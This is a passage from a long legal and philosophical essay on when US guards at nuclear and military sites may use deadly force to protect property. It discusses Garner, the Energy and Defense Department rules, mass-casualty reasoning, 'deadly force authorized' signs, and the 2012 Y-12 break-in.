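The best argument for the property exceptions is that they apply Garner by deciding in advance which thefts are dangerous. Officers already judge suspects partly by their crimes, since Garner lets them shoot a fleeing man who has probably committed a violent one. White did not count burglary as a violent crime because burglars seldom hurt anyone. He wrote that burglary is not "so dangerous as automatically to justify" deadly force, which leaves open the possibility that another crime is. Stealing plutonium is a good candidate because it is hard to think of a harmless reason for doing it.

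Under Garner, a threat to others may not have to be immediate to justify deadly force. White wrote that police may not shoot a suspect who poses "no immediate threat to the officer and no threat to others". Since "immediate" applies only to the threat to the officer, a threat to a distant city next month could count. This argument was stronger in 1985 than it is now, because the test in Graham includes whether the suspect poses an immediate threat to the officers or others.

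Classifying the danger in advance also leaves the decision to people with the time and knowledge to make it. A guard cannot work out in three seconds what a bomb-maker could do with 500 grams of plutonium.

The main objection is that *Garner* requires a judgment about the particular suspect. Tennessee had also decided in advance whom its police could shoot, and O'Connor, in dissent, defended the statute partly on that ground. The majority asked what Hymon could reasonably have believed about Garner, who was young, slight and unarmed, and held that the burglary alone could not justify shooting him. The Energy Department's classification has less democratic authority than Tennessee's statute because it was made by officials rather than a legislature.

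Barnes strengthens this objection. Kagan repeated an earlier warning that there is no "on/off switch" for deciding when force is reasonable, and a Category II threshold that made every necessary shooting constitutional would be such a switch. One uranium disc can be in Category II while another, ten grams lighter, is in Category III. The Energy Department can set its threshold there, but it is hard to believe that the constitutionality of a shooting depends on those ten grams.

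The objection defeats the idea that the footnote settles every case, but it is much weaker against the more modest claim that a guard may consider what a thief is taking, among other circumstances. A guard who sees an employee carry plutonium toward his car and ignore orders to stop knows something important about that employee, whereas Hymon knew nothing comparable about Garner. So a property exception can satisfy the Fourth Amendment, and probably would in the cases officials had in mind when they wrote it, but it can't guarantee that a shooting is constitutional. A court would probably uphold the rule as written and strike down particular uses of it, much as the Supreme Court did with Tennessee's statute.

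The same reasoning applies to the Defense Department's exceptions, but the guard has one advantage because the exceptions cover only property defined as creating an imminent threat to life if stolen or sabotaged. An undated Army police course, *The Use of Deadly Force*, teaches that soldiers may shoot to prevent the theft of working weapons or ammunition, then discusses Garner as "the Constitutional issue".

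### An armed thief, an unarmed thief and a protester

If a thief points a rifle at the guards while loading plutonium into a truck, the guards do not need the property exception. Garner and every policy described above allow them to shoot a suspect who threatens them with a weapon. The guards also have a strong case if the thief has a gun on his belt and never touches it, because an armed man stealing plutonium has shown a dangerous purpose and the means to hurt anyone who interferes.

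An unarmed employee who has hidden 500 grams of plutonium metal under his coat is a harder case. Under the department's classification, the theft itself is enough to justify deadly force, but a judge who looked at the employee as an individual would consider more facts. The shooting would probably be reasonable if he refused repeated orders, ran for a waiting car and was about to get away, but it would be unreasonable if the guard recognized him as a confused new technician who had walked out of the wrong door.

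The footnote is least convincing if the employee drops the can and runs, even though the department attached it to the clause that covers fleeing thieves. Most of the danger came from the plutonium, and he no longer has it. Unless he has more hidden somewhere or has hurt or threatened someone, his situation looks much more like Garner's at the fence.

Neither nuclear clause covers a protester who cuts through the outer fence and paints a slogan on a wall, because he has not stolen anything or sabotaged a weapon or nuclear material. Nothing about him suggests a threat to life either. If he reaches a weapon and starts hitting it with a hammer, he may literally be committing sabotage, and he might be an attacker posing as a protester. But under Barnes, the guard has to consider everything he has seen. If the man has been singing hymns and holding up a banner for ten minutes, a reasonable guard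 would probably walk over and arrest him.

### Whether a guard could be held liable

No court appears to have ruled on a shooting under either department's property exception. Such shootings are at most very rare, and a lawsuit over one might not produce a ruling on the exception. Justice Department officials noted in their 1995 commentary that deadly-force cases often end on other grounds before the court decides whether the force was wrongful.

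A state could prosecute a guard for homicide. His main protection would be Supremacy Clause immunity, which comes from the part of the Constitution that places federal law above state law. In 1889 David Neagle, a deputy U.S. marshal guarding Supreme Court Justice Stephen Field, shot dead a man who had attacked Field in a California railway restaurant. California held Neagle on a murder charge, but a federal court ordered his release. The Supreme Court upheld that order in In re Neagle (1890) because Neagle had been carrying out a federal duty and had done no more than was necessary and proper.

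The Energy Department cited Neagle in its 1985 preamble for the principle that state laws on deadly force do not properly limit its guards. That principle is too broad, because the immunity covers only necessary and proper acts, and a prosecutor could still argue that the guard should have shut the gate. Neagle himself was also protecting a man's life, not property. A contractor's guard might have to persuade the court that he counts as a federal officer at all, although the department described its whole protective force as federal officers.

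The dead man's family would find it hard to sue the guard for violating the Constitution. Garner's father sued under a federal statute that covers state and local officials. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Has Made It Difficult to Sue Immigration Agents* explains that Congress never passed a similar statute for federal officials. The Supreme Court allowed a suit against federal officers without one in Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents (1971), but judges now rarely extend that decision to new situations. According to Corrections1, the Court unanimously refused in 2025 to extend it to excessive force by federal prison officers.

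Lower courts have rejected damages claims under Bivens in cases closer to a nuclear guard's. FEDagent's *Fifth Circuit Declines to Extend Bivens to Fourth Amendment Claims* describes a case in which police at a veterans' hospital wrestled a man to the ground and put him in a chokehold. Bloomberg Law's *Secret Service Defeats Citizen Journalist’s Damages Suit Appeal* reports that an appeals court distinguished protective guarding from the ordinary law enforcement in Bivens. A lawyer for a guard at a plutonium plant would use that distinction.

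The family could also sue the federal government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people recover damages for some wrongs by federal employees. Denise Mejia sued under the Act after a federal officer shot her in the hand, according to FEDagent's *Ninth Circuit Puts Egbert On Full Display In Declining to Extend Bivens*. The Act generally does not cover contractors, so the family of someone shot by a contractor's guard would more likely sue the guard and his company under state law. In 1985, the Energy Department decided that its agreement with each contractor would specify who pays for a guard's legal defense, and it promised every guard a copy.

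Even if a court found the shooting unconstitutional, the guard might not have to pay damages. The appeals court in Garner held that Hymon was not personally liable, because he had relied in good faith on the Tennessee statute. A guard who followed Part 1047 could make the same argument.

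## Mass-casualty potential as the justification

A guard may escape punishment for a shooting and still have killed someone he had no moral right to kill. Defenders of the property exceptions reply that a guard who shoots to keep plutonium from a thief is really protecting people. Their case, the mass-casualty argument, runs as follows:

1. The property can kill many people.
2. A thief may well use it, or pass it on to someone who will.
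3. Once it is gone, there may be no later chance to stop the harm.
4. Stopping the theft is therefore defense of others, which can justify deadly force.

The Energy Department assumed the argument's conclusion when it classed the theft of nuclear material as a significant threat of death. But the argument's premises are true of only some thefts. Even when they are all true, the justification also depends on whether the guard may kill the person he is aiming at to protect others.

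### The argument from strategic value

A government might also claim a right to kill to protect property because the country's defense depends on it, regardless of whether the property endangers bystanders. Suppose a thief steals the formula for a coating that hides bombers from radar. Nobody could kill a crowd with the formula, but a rival air force could use it to find the bombers. The Army accepted this strategic-value argument in its 1983 rule, *Deadly force*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. The US Navy's training slide *Deadly Force* lists assets "involving national security" and assets "inherently dangerous to others" as separate grounds for shooting. The Department of Defense no longer treats strategic value by itself as enough to justify deadly force.

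The strategic-value argument is strongest when the asset saves lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives the example of Valerie, who is about to save Billy's life when Amanda attacks her. The attack will only break Valerie's finger, but it will stop her from saving Billy. It seems plausible that Valerie may use more force than a broken finger alone would justify, though how much more is hard to say. Someone who steals a part from a missile-warning radar resembles Amanda, because the theft may leave a city without warning of an attack.

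In that case, though, the justification comes from the lives in the city, and nobody there dies unless an enemy attacks while the part is missing. If no lives were at stake, only a military advantage would remain, and the government would be ranking it above the thief's life much as an owner might rank his gold. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers for a military advantage, but only in war.

### Testing the premises

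A working nuclear weapon can kill many people. Whether other stolen property could do so depends on its amount and form. A vial of nerve agent could kill many people without a second theft, but a can with 500 grams of plutonium metal holds a quarter of a Category I quantity, so a bomb-maker would need more from somewhere else. The mass-casualty justification therefore applies to the can only if thieves could combine material from several thefts or kill many people by scattering the contents.

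The claim that a thief "may well" use the property covers a huge range of probabilities. He might instead want to sell it, blackmail someone or embarrass his employer. In its August 1978 proposal on private plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to set protection according to the odds that thieves could build a bomb, because an explosion would be so disastrous. Ignoring those odds is sensible when designing a vault, since excess protection only wastes money, but it is a bad way to decide whom to shoot because a guard could kill someone needlessly. *Self-Defense* (Alexander 2011) points out that a defender always acts before the harm he fears, yet almost nobody in the very large philosophical literature had discussed how probable that harm must be.

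The premise about later chances replaces the usual requirement that a threat be imminent. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019), a law review article, argues for dropping that requirement altogether because, if force is the only way to prevent an attack, making the defender wait takes away his only defense. On this view, it doesn't matter how long a thief would need to build a bomb.

But people are bad at knowing such things months ahead, and requiring imminence is a crude protection against their mistakes. The article extends its reasoning even to preventive war. Without some other limit, that reasoning might let a guard shoot a man who had only bought a map of the site and talked about robbing it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, asked whether someone loses his protection against being killed if he only intends a future murder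 or is preparing for one, and left the question open. The property exceptions settle it in practice by requiring the guard to wait until a theft or some other listed act is under way.

### Liability and the lesser evil

Philosophers generally recognize two justifications for a killing like this. One is that the person is liable to defensive killing, meaning that because of what he has done, killing him would not violate his rights. The standard example is a man trying to murder someone out of jealousy. The other is that the killing is the lesser evil, meaning that the victim keeps his rights but the stakes are high enough to override them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a lesser-evil killing must prevent much more harm than it causes, and that most people think the victim's side is owed compensation.

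On McMahan's account, a person is liable if he is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm and has no objective justification for his action, even if he is not to blame. McMahan's example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and is about to kill a pedestrian. The driver is liable because he chose to drive, knowing that it carried a small risk to others, and the risk came true.

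An employee might take plutonium to show a newspaper how bad the plant's security is. He means no harm, but he knows that someone who does might get it from him, and he has chosen a much bigger risk than the careful driver did. If the plutonium would end up with a bomb-maker, he is liable on McMahan's account. Seth Lazar objects that a slightly risky choice followed by bad luck is too little to make someone liable to be killed. The objection is a good one for the driver but weak for the employee, who took more than a slight risk. Jonathan Quong would spare the driver because careful driving is a justified practice and nobody has a right that others refrain from it, but this reasoning could not defend taking plutonium home.

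A technician whom thieves have tricked into carrying out a sealed box of plutonium, however, is not liable to be killed. In a similar case McMahan describes, a villain has secretly wired a man's phone to a bomb, so that his next call will kill someone. Neither man has reason to suspect the danger, so neither is responsible for the threat or liable. If nothing else would stop the box from reaching the thieves, a guard might be justified in shooting the technician as the lesser evil, but he would wrong an innocent man by killing him.

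### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a completed theft has a 2 percent chance of leading to 100,000 deaths. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. On average, each completed theft would then cause 0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000 deaths. A guard who sees an intruder has to judge how likely it is that the intruder is a thief who will get away with the material unless someone stops him.

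| Chance that the intruder is a capable thief | Expected deaths if nobody stops him |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 20 |
| 1 in 2 | 1,000 |

If expected deaths were enough to justify shooting, a guard could shoot anyone with more than a 1-in-2,000 chance of being a capable thief. The 20 expected deaths for the 1-in-100 intruder show why officials take intruders seriously, but he is 99 percent likely not to be a capable thief. About 50 of every 5,000 such intruders would be capable thieves, and one of their thefts would lead to the catastrophe. Shooting all 5,000 would save 100,000 lives on average and kill about 4,950 people who were not capable thieves.

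Some people would accept that trade, but they would have to defend it as the lesser evil, since most of the people killed would have done nothing to lose their right to life. The same reasoning would also justify a guard in pushing a janitor in front of a suspicious truck if that would stop it, which few people would accept.

The arithmetic is also too sensitive to the size of the disaster. If the theft could lead to ten million deaths instead of 100,000, the 1-in-100,000 intruder would represent two expected deaths. By this reasoning the guard could now shoot him, even though he might be a lost hiker and has done nothing more than before.

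The figure of 20 also overstates what shooting would achieve, because the guard has other ways to stop the intruder. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, argued that a defender should compare his options by the difference each one makes. In Lazar's example, which also uses invented numbers, disarming an attacker has a 50 percent chance of success and would break her rib, while shooting her dead has a 90 percent chance. The defender must decide whether the extra 40 percentage points justify killing her instead of breaking her rib.

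Suppose that shutting the gate and chasing the intruder would stop a capable thief 95 percent of the time, and shooting him would do so 99 percent of the time. For the 1-in-100 intruder, shooting would prevent only 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 more expected deaths than shutting the gate and giving chase, and it would probably kill him. Now suppose he comes out of the vault with a can and keeps going after the guard orders him to stop. The guard might reasonably raise the chance to 1 in 2. Shooting would then prevent 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 more expected deaths, and the guard would have good evidence that the man is liable.

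Lazar considers who would be harmed as well as how many, and gives harm to an attacker less weight than harm to a bystander. McMahan likewise argued in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that a victim should break an attacker's arm rather than do a smaller injury to someone uninvolved. A guard who doesn't know whether he is facing a thief or a lost technician doesn't know how much weight to give the man's life, so he has a reason to find out if there is time to shout.

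### Harmless intruders and long causal chains

A guard will sometimes shoot a person who was no danger to anyone. McMahan discusses a villain who points a gun at you and starts to squeeze the trigger, when neither of you knows that the gun is empty. Most people think you may shoot him. McMahan was drawn to the view that the villain is liable, but in the end kept the requirement that a liable person be responsible for a real threat. Later work has moved toward liability in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a prankster who points a realistic fake gun at someone and threatens to kill him. Some philosophers, among them McMahan in 2011, hold that the prankster is liable because he is to blame for a situation in which someone must be harmed.

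That reply works for someone who grabs a can of plutonium as a stunt, since he can guess what the guards will think. It does not work for a man who wanders through an open door, and it works poorly for a protester at the outer fence, who has trespassed but has not pretended to steal anything. The mass-casualty argument therefore gives very little support to shooting people merely for being near dangerous property, though it does support shooting them for what they do with it.

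Another objection is that the thief may never hurt anyone himself, since he sells the plutonium, someone else builds a bomb, and a third person sets it off. Some philosophers hold that only the person who directly poses a threat is liable to be killed. The encyclopedia's test case is a murder with poisoned arrows, in which Annabel makes the arrows, Annika poisons them and Andy shoots. If the victim can save herself only by shooting Annabel, it seems hard to forbid her to do so. Defenders of the strict view can make an exception for people working together, which would cover a member of a terrorist cell but perhaps not a freelance thief who sells to strangers.

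McMahan thinks a person can be liable for harm that someone else carries out. An official who invents legal excuses for torture can be liable for the torture, but a murderer's mother is not liable for the murder, although it would not have happened without her. The thief is much more like the official. He supplies the hardest part of a bomb to get, as people had argued since the 1970s, and he can foresee why a buyer might want it. Some philosophers set a stricter standard for holding enablers liable, because enabling harm seems less bad than doing it. A man who knowingly sells stolen plutonium would probably meet that standard too.

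The length of the chain matters more because each link may fail. The invented 2 percent could come from multiplying three guesses:

0.5 (police do not recover the plutonium) × 0.2 (it reaches people who can build a working bomb) × 0.2 (they set it off in a city) = 0.02

If any one of these guesses is ten times too high, so is the 2,000.

### Recapture

If the police could reliably recover the plutonium, the guard would have no need to shoot. If they failed 5 percent of the time instead of 50, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 0.2 percent, and the 1-in-100 intruder would represent two expected deaths instead of 20. Recovering the material is also more promising for plutonium than for nerve agent, which a thief could release the same day.

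On the other hand, a can that fits under a coat could be anywhere within a few hours, and the police have to succeed every time. The search would also do damage if Ayres was right that it might extend to whole cities. So the answer depends on the theft. Guards should probably follow a truck that is driving across empty desert with a helicopter overhead and a roadblock in front, but they may never have another chance to stop a man with a can who is about to disappear into a crowded station.

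A site's managers can also make shooting necessary through neglect. The encyclopedia describes a man who destroys his stun gun while someone is attacking him, so that he has to use his pistol. His shot does not seem to meet the necessity requirement, and the same may be true if he knew the attack was likely and left the stun gun at home. Managers who leave a gate broken for a year to save money are in much the same position. The guard is not to blame for the gate and may still be right to fire, but the managers share responsibility for the death.

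### Deterrence

Officials may also want thieves to know that guards will shoot, in order to deter future thefts. Deterrence is a different reason from defending people against the current thief. If he drops what he stole and runs, killing him would probably defend no one, but it might still deter others. Killing him for that purpose would use his death as a means of influencing other people. McMahan has suggested that someone may be liable to a certain amount of harm to stop the threat he poses, but to less harm if it uses him as a means.

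The evidence for deterrence is not strong, as the Supreme Court found in Garner, and the most dangerous nuclear thieves might be as ready to die as the Munich attackers were. Deterrence is a decent reason to post armed guards and publicize their presence, since neither hurts anyone, but it can't justify a particular shot.

### Stretching the argument to any valuable secret

With enough imagination, someone could connect almost any secret to a large number of deaths. Suppose a stolen radar design has a 1-in-10,000 chance of tipping a war that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, five times that of the 1-in-100 intruder. A government that relied on expected deaths alone could soon allow guards to shoot people to stop the theft of radar designs, and then of trade secrets that help pay for the air force.

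The best reply is that someone who steals plutonium gets the main ingredient of the weapon that would kill people. A stolen radar design makes a country easier to attack, but other people would still have to start the war and fight it with their own weapons. This difference is one of degree, and it doesn't neatly separate objects from information. A list of informants, for example, can be deadlier than a truckload of low-enriched reactor fuel. The justification depends on how short and how likely the path is from having the thing to killing people with it, and the same is true for AI model weights.

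Officials will be tempted to exaggerate the danger to life, because permission to shoot also protects things they value for other reasons. The Army's 1983 rule is evidence of this temptation. A fixed list of protected items helps, as long as officials have to justify each one by the danger to life.

### Conditions for a sound property exception

The mass-casualty argument can justify a property exception, but only a narrow one that meets these conditions:

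1. The property, in the amount and form that thieves could realistically collect, gives whoever holds it the means to kill many people.
2. The thief, or someone he could plausibly supply, has a realistic prospect of using it that way, without first getting other things that are just as hard to obtain.
3. Once the property is gone, nobody has a reliable way to recover it, disable it or protect the people it threatens.
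4. Shooting is likely to prevent the loss. If an accomplice has already driven away with the plutonium, killing the lookout who stayed behind protects nobody.
5. The guard has strong evidence that this particular person is knowingly stealing, sabotaging or seizing the property. Being in a forbidden place is not enough.
6. No milder method would work nearly as well, and the site has made a serious effort to provide gates, alarms and enough guards for milder methods to succeed.
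7. The shot does not put bystanders in danger out of proportion to the harm it is likely to prevent.
8. Officials have listed the property in advance, at least by type, because it meets the first three conditions. Its price, secrecy or military usefulness does not qualify it.
9. The government investigates every shooting and compensates the family if the dead person turns out not to have been knowingly involved.

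## What "use of deadly force authorized" signs mean

Many American military bases have signs at the boundary with the words "use of deadly force authorized". The signs give notice that entering without permission is a crime and that the guards may use deadly force in some circumstances, which the signs do not list. Neither the Defense Department nor the Energy Department lists trespass among its grounds for deadly force, though people often take the signs to mean that guards may shoot anyone who walks past them.

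### The law behind the signs

A typical Air Force sign has the word WARNING at the top. The text below it states that entering without the installation commander's permission is unlawful and that guards may search anyone inside. The sign also cites section 21 of the Internal Security Act of 1950, now 50 U.S.C. 797. *UFC 3-120-01* (2003), a since-canceled Department of Defense design standard, required WARNING and the deadly-force line to be red. It set the letter height at 62 millimeters for WARNING and 9 millimeters for the legal citation.

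The small print identifies the law that makes entering without permission a crime. The law is part of a 1950 act that Congress passed mainly to control Communist organizations, and Congress repealed many of the surrounding sections in 1993. Under Section 797 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, anyone who willfully violates a "defense property security regulation" can receive a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. These regulations can cover entry to a base, lighting, and fire protection, among other matters. The same penalty applies to violations of NASA's security regulations. Section 797 does not deal with guards' use of force.

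Section 797 also punishes nobody until an official has issued a regulation. The Department of Defense's *Security of DoD Installations and Resources* (Instruction 5200.08, 2005) gives that job to commanders, who must have a legal adviser review their rules and must post them clearly. A commander may remove people who threaten the orderly running of a base and order them not to return. Returning after such an order is a separate crime under 18 U.S.C. 1382, punishable by up to six months in prison, and the commander may hold a civilian who does so until the civil authorities arrive. The instruction also covers temporary "National Defense Areas", such as the crash site of a military aircraft. Neither the instruction nor section 797 mentions deadly force.

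Guards get their authority to shoot from Directive 5210.56, the Department of Defense's rule on force, and from the services' own instructions. The directive requires signs at public entrances, but the restrictions it specifically mentions are on bringing weapons into federal buildings. It does not make a guard's authority depend on a deadly-force sign. Even if the sign were missing, a guard could shoot to stop the theft of a missile when nothing less would work.

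A missing sign would matter more to a prosecutor, who has to prove that the trespasser acted willfully. An older U.S. Army text warns that failing to post conspicuous signs "may seriously hamper" a criminal case. It calls for signs at every entrance and along the boundary, unless they would draw attention to a place the Army is trying to hide.

The wording also varies. In *Conflicting Signs Standards*, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers told staff that the Army's model restricted-area sign would suit only some of the Corps's civil works sites, and that the Corps's ordinary notice to visitors met the requirement to identify a restricted area.

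The same words can also refer to different rules at different times. A deadly-force sign at an Army post in 1985 referred to the Army's 1983 rule, which was broader than current policy.

### Energy Department trespass notices

The Energy Department's own trespass rule, *Trespassing on Department of Energy Property* (Part 860 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations), applies only to property where the department has posted a notice of the prohibitions and penalties. The notice must therefore cover the penalties a court may impose on a trespasser, but need not mention the force a guard may use.

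The penalty depends on whether the site is enclosed. PRIA's *Sneak Onto Utah Uranium Site and You May Go to Jail* gives the maximum for open land as a $5,000 fine, summarizing a notice for Crescent Junction, Utah, where the department buries waste from uranium milling. If a fence, wall or roof encloses the place, the maximum is a $100,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The same penalties apply at a plutonium plant, although a guard there may have to prevent the theft of material that Crescent Junction does not have.

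The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have made Part 860 expire on July 13, 2031, unless the department extended it. The department withdrew that rule on July 9, 2026, after receiving objections, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but a companion proposal with the same aim remains. Part 1047, which contains the rules on shooting, was not on the list of regulations that would expire, so if Part 860 had expired, the department would have lost its trespass rule, but its guards could still have used deadly force in the same five circumstances.

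### An encounter, step by step

A man who walks past the signs at an Air Force base and heads for a bunker of shoulder-fired missiles has committed a misdemeanor if he knows he is not allowed in. Most people who cross such a boundary face nothing worse than an arrest or a fine. At MacDill Air Force Base in Florida, a marine patrol stops and cites boaters who enter the restricted waters, according to the 927th Air Refueling Wing's *Keep the fines at Bay*. On flight lines, Air Force Global Strike Command treats crossing a painted red line, or "breaking red", as an automatic security violation. Many who do it are probably airmen and contractors who have lost track of where they are.

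A guard who sees the man should challenge him. The Department of the Air Force tells its guards to order a person to "HALT" before firing, when feasible. The sign cannot replace that warning, but it affects how the guard may interpret what he sees. A man who has passed several signs in daylight is less likely to be lost than one who wandered in through fog.

The guard is not allowed to fire a warning shot. Inside the United States, the Department of Defense makes one exception, for protecting Navy ships and piers from an approaching boat. Only specially certified personnel may fire the shot, and they must fire it over the water, with a clear line of fire and no other reasonable way to learn the intentions of the people aboard.

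If the man stops, the guard can question him and have him removed or held for the civil authorities. If he sits down and refuses to move, the Department of the Air Force calls him passively resistant, and guards may lift him, carry him or use painful holds. They may also use holds if he pulls away. If he attacks them in a way that threatens injury but not death, they may use weapons such as pepper spray or a baton. The Air Force's scale of force matches firearms only to a person who has the ability, opportunity and intent to kill or seriously injure someone. The scale is a guide that guards do not have to work through in order, and it puts a man who is merely in the wrong place at the lowest level.

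We Are The Mighty's *This is what happens if you try to illegally enter Area 51* gives a popular version of this test. It correctly explains that the sign does not require guards to shoot, and that an intruder must first show intent, opportunity and capability. However, it counts the ability to damage or destroy "resources" as enough, which is too broad. A man about to smash the windshield of a parked Air Force truck meets all three conditions, but the guard may use only non-deadly force to protect it.

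Now suppose the man turns and runs back toward the road. Under Directive 5210.56 the guard may not shoot him, because trespass does not involve inflicting or threatening serious injury, and his escape puts nobody in danger. The Department of the Air Force uses looser wording in one place, allowing deadly force when it reasonably appears necessary to arrest someone who has probably committed "a serious offense". That wording should not make the shot lawful, because trespass is a misdemeanor, the services may tighten the directive's limits but not loosen them, and the Constitution would forbid shooting him anyway.

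If the man escapes by car, the guard may not fire just to disable it. The Air Force also forbids guards to put themselves needlessly in a position where they have to shoot, such as by stepping in front of a fleeing vehicle. A guard who did that would have broken Air Force rules even if a court upheld the shooting.

If the man keeps walking toward the bunker instead, the guard has more reason to worry and can justify more force, such as tackling him or releasing a dog, but not deadly force, because the man isn't yet stealing a missile. The guard may use deadly force if the man reaches for what looks like a gun, because he then appears to threaten someone's life. The guard may also use it if the man starts to take or sabotage a missile and nothing less will stop him, because the missiles are inherently dangerous property. At an Energy Department site the sequence would be similar, with a plutonium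 vault in place of the bunker.

### Nevada in 2019

Two events in Nevada in 2019 tested these rules on neighboring land with different guards. The Nevada National Security Site, where the government once tested nuclear weapons, belongs to the Energy Department. It borders an Air Force training range that includes the secret base known as Area 51.

On January 28, 2019, a man drove through a gate at the Energy Department's site, and officers chased him for about eight miles. He got out and walked toward them with a cylindrical object in his hand, ignoring orders to stop, and they shot him dead. The radio station KPEL's article *Seriously, ‘Storming’ Area 51 Would Get You Killed* places the shooting at Area 51 and attributes it to the man's failure to obey orders to leave.

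Disobeying an order to leave is not one of the five circumstances in which an Energy Department guard may use deadly force. Deadly force could be allowed against someone who walks toward armed officers with an unidentified object after a car chase, if the officers reasonably believe the object is a weapon. The officers therefore seem to have been protecting people rather than property, and there is no sign that the man was stealing anything. This is an inference from what he did, not an official finding of the officers' legal grounds.

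That summer, a joke event on Facebook invited people to storm Area 51 on September 20, on the theory that the guards could not stop everyone. More than two million people said they would go. KPEL warned that trying to enter a base in large numbers would be suicidal. A few thousand people came to the nearby desert towns, and much smaller groups visited the gates. Police made a handful of arrests, but nobody stormed the base, and the guards did not shoot anyone.

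A crowd would not have given the guards a new ground for shooting. If a thousand people had run across the line, each would have been a trespasser, and most would presumably have come to take photographs. A few guards cannot tackle a thousand people, so lesser force would have failed sooner, making it easier to show that deadly force was necessary. But a guard could still have lawfully shot only in response to a threat to someone's life or an attempt to steal or sabotage something on the protected list.

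Smaller intrusions in Nevada had also ended without gunfire. Ten days before the event, sheriff's deputies arrested two Dutch video makers who had driven a few miles into the Energy Department's site. They spent a few days in jail and paid fines. In 2014, according to KPEL, soldiers with M-16 rifles stopped a tour bus that had strayed into the Area 51 restricted zone, and the people on board were only fined.

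### Shootings and the public record

More recently, in August 2025, security forces at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona shot and killed a civilian who tried to drive onto the base illegally at about 2:30 a.m., according to Slayton in *Air Force security kills driver who attempted to breach base*. The driver had crashed into the gate. John Probst, a retired Air Force colonel who heads an association for its security forces, said in *Air Force Investigating After Security Forces Kill Civilian* (2025) that such incidents were rare but could happen at almost any base.

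The early reports do not establish why the guards fired. A car coming through a gate can kill the people standing there, so the most likely justification is again the protection of people. If the car had already stopped and the driver posed no other threat, the illegal entry alone would not have justified the shooting.

These two deaths are too few to show whether guards in the United States have ever killed someone solely to stop the theft of a protected asset. Both encounters began with a driver at a gate, and neither involved a known theft. Answering that question would require reviewing shootings by every military service and by the Energy Department's protective force, including those that never reached a court or the national news. It would also require separating thieves who threatened someone from those who did not.

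Official reports on these shootings can be hard to get. In the Department of the Air Force, a senior commander decides whether to convene a review board after guards use force. A board examines whether the guards acted within their authority, with advice from members including a lawyer, a psychologist and a front-line security supervisor. The commander largely controls who sees the report for the first 90 days, after which the Air Force may use a redacted version for training. All the reports go to the Air Force Security Forces Center, so if an Air Force guard has killed someone only to stop a theft, the evidence may be in its files rather than in public.

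## Peace-activist intrusions and guards who did not shoot

The public record is much fuller on guards who did not shoot, because peace activists have broken into American nuclear sites for decades and sought publicity for it. Most of them belong to the Plowshares movement, a loose network of mainly Catholic pacifists. Religion & Politics' *Break-in at Y-12* (2015) traces the movement's inspiration to Dorothy Day, a socialist who became a Catholic pacifist, and names the brothers Philip and Daniel Berrigan as its leaders.

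The first Plowshares action took place in September 1980. According to The Washington Post's *The Prophets of Oak Ridge* (2013), the Berrigans and six others got into a General Electric weapons plant in King of Prussia, Pennsylvania, hammered on Minuteman missiles and poured blood on documents. The movement's name comes from the biblical prophecy that nations will beat their swords into plowshares. Later groups have followed roughly the same ritual. They cut their way in, hammer on something, pour blood, hang banners and wait for the guards, so an experienced guard may recognize them.

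### The break-in at Y-12

The best-documented case is the break-in on July 28, 2012, at Y-12, the Energy Department's uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The intruders were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun who had taught in Nigeria; Michael Walli, 63, a Vietnam veteran; and Gregory Boertje-Obed, 57, a house painter who had left the Army as a conscientious objector. Boertje-Obed had already taken part in five break-ins at weapons sites, according to *What Happens When You Break Into America's Nuclear Bomb Factory*, Literary Hub's extract from a book by the Washington Post reporter Dan Zak. Schlosser's *Break-In at Y-12* (2015) reported that the three had planned the intrusion for more than a year and did not want to steal anything.

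They knew that guards might shoot them, and Zak writes that they were prepared to die. Boertje-Obed told the Post that they had thought of going on a Sunday, when the guards might feel more charitable.

The three activists cut through a boundary fence at about 3 a.m. and later through three more fences around the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, the plant's main uranium store. A sign on the way in warned that deadly force was authorized beyond that point. By 4:29 they had passed the last fence and were 75 feet from the building. They painted slogans on it, splashed it with human blood and used hammers to chip concrete from the base of a guard tower.

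Peter Stockton and Lydia Dennett of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) wrote in *Security at Y-12 nun too good* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012) that the activists came within 20 feet of nuclear material. They put the plant's stock of bomb-grade uranium at 300 to 400 metric tons, which is tens of thousands of times the Category I threshold. The 20 feet included a concrete wall built to withstand a crashing aircraft, and the three activists had no tools more powerful than hammers, so the uranium was harder to reach than the distance suggests. But they had several minutes at the wall before anyone came, and a group with explosives would have had just as long.

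### The first guard on the scene

At 4:35 a single guard, Kirk Garland, drove up. He was 52 and had guarded nuclear sites for 30 years. He had spent 21 of those years at Rocky Flats, a plutonium plant near Denver, where he had dealt with peace protesters.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) harshly criticizes what Garland did next. He stayed in his vehicle for a while, answering a call from a supervisor, and told investigators that he did not notice the three until they walked up and "surrendered". He did not draw his gun or keep it safe from them, and he let them wander and take things out of their backpacks. When a supervisor arrived and told him to provide cover, he kept looking away from the three.

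Garland gave a different account. He told Oak Ridge Today that he was alone with the activists for three to five minutes, that they followed his spoken commands and that he called for backup. He saw no threat, mainly because of their age, and said he would have reacted differently if they had pulled a knife. He told the Post that it would have been unsafe for one man to try to handcuff three people. Rice supported his account on one disputed point, saying in POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* that he never took his eyes off them.

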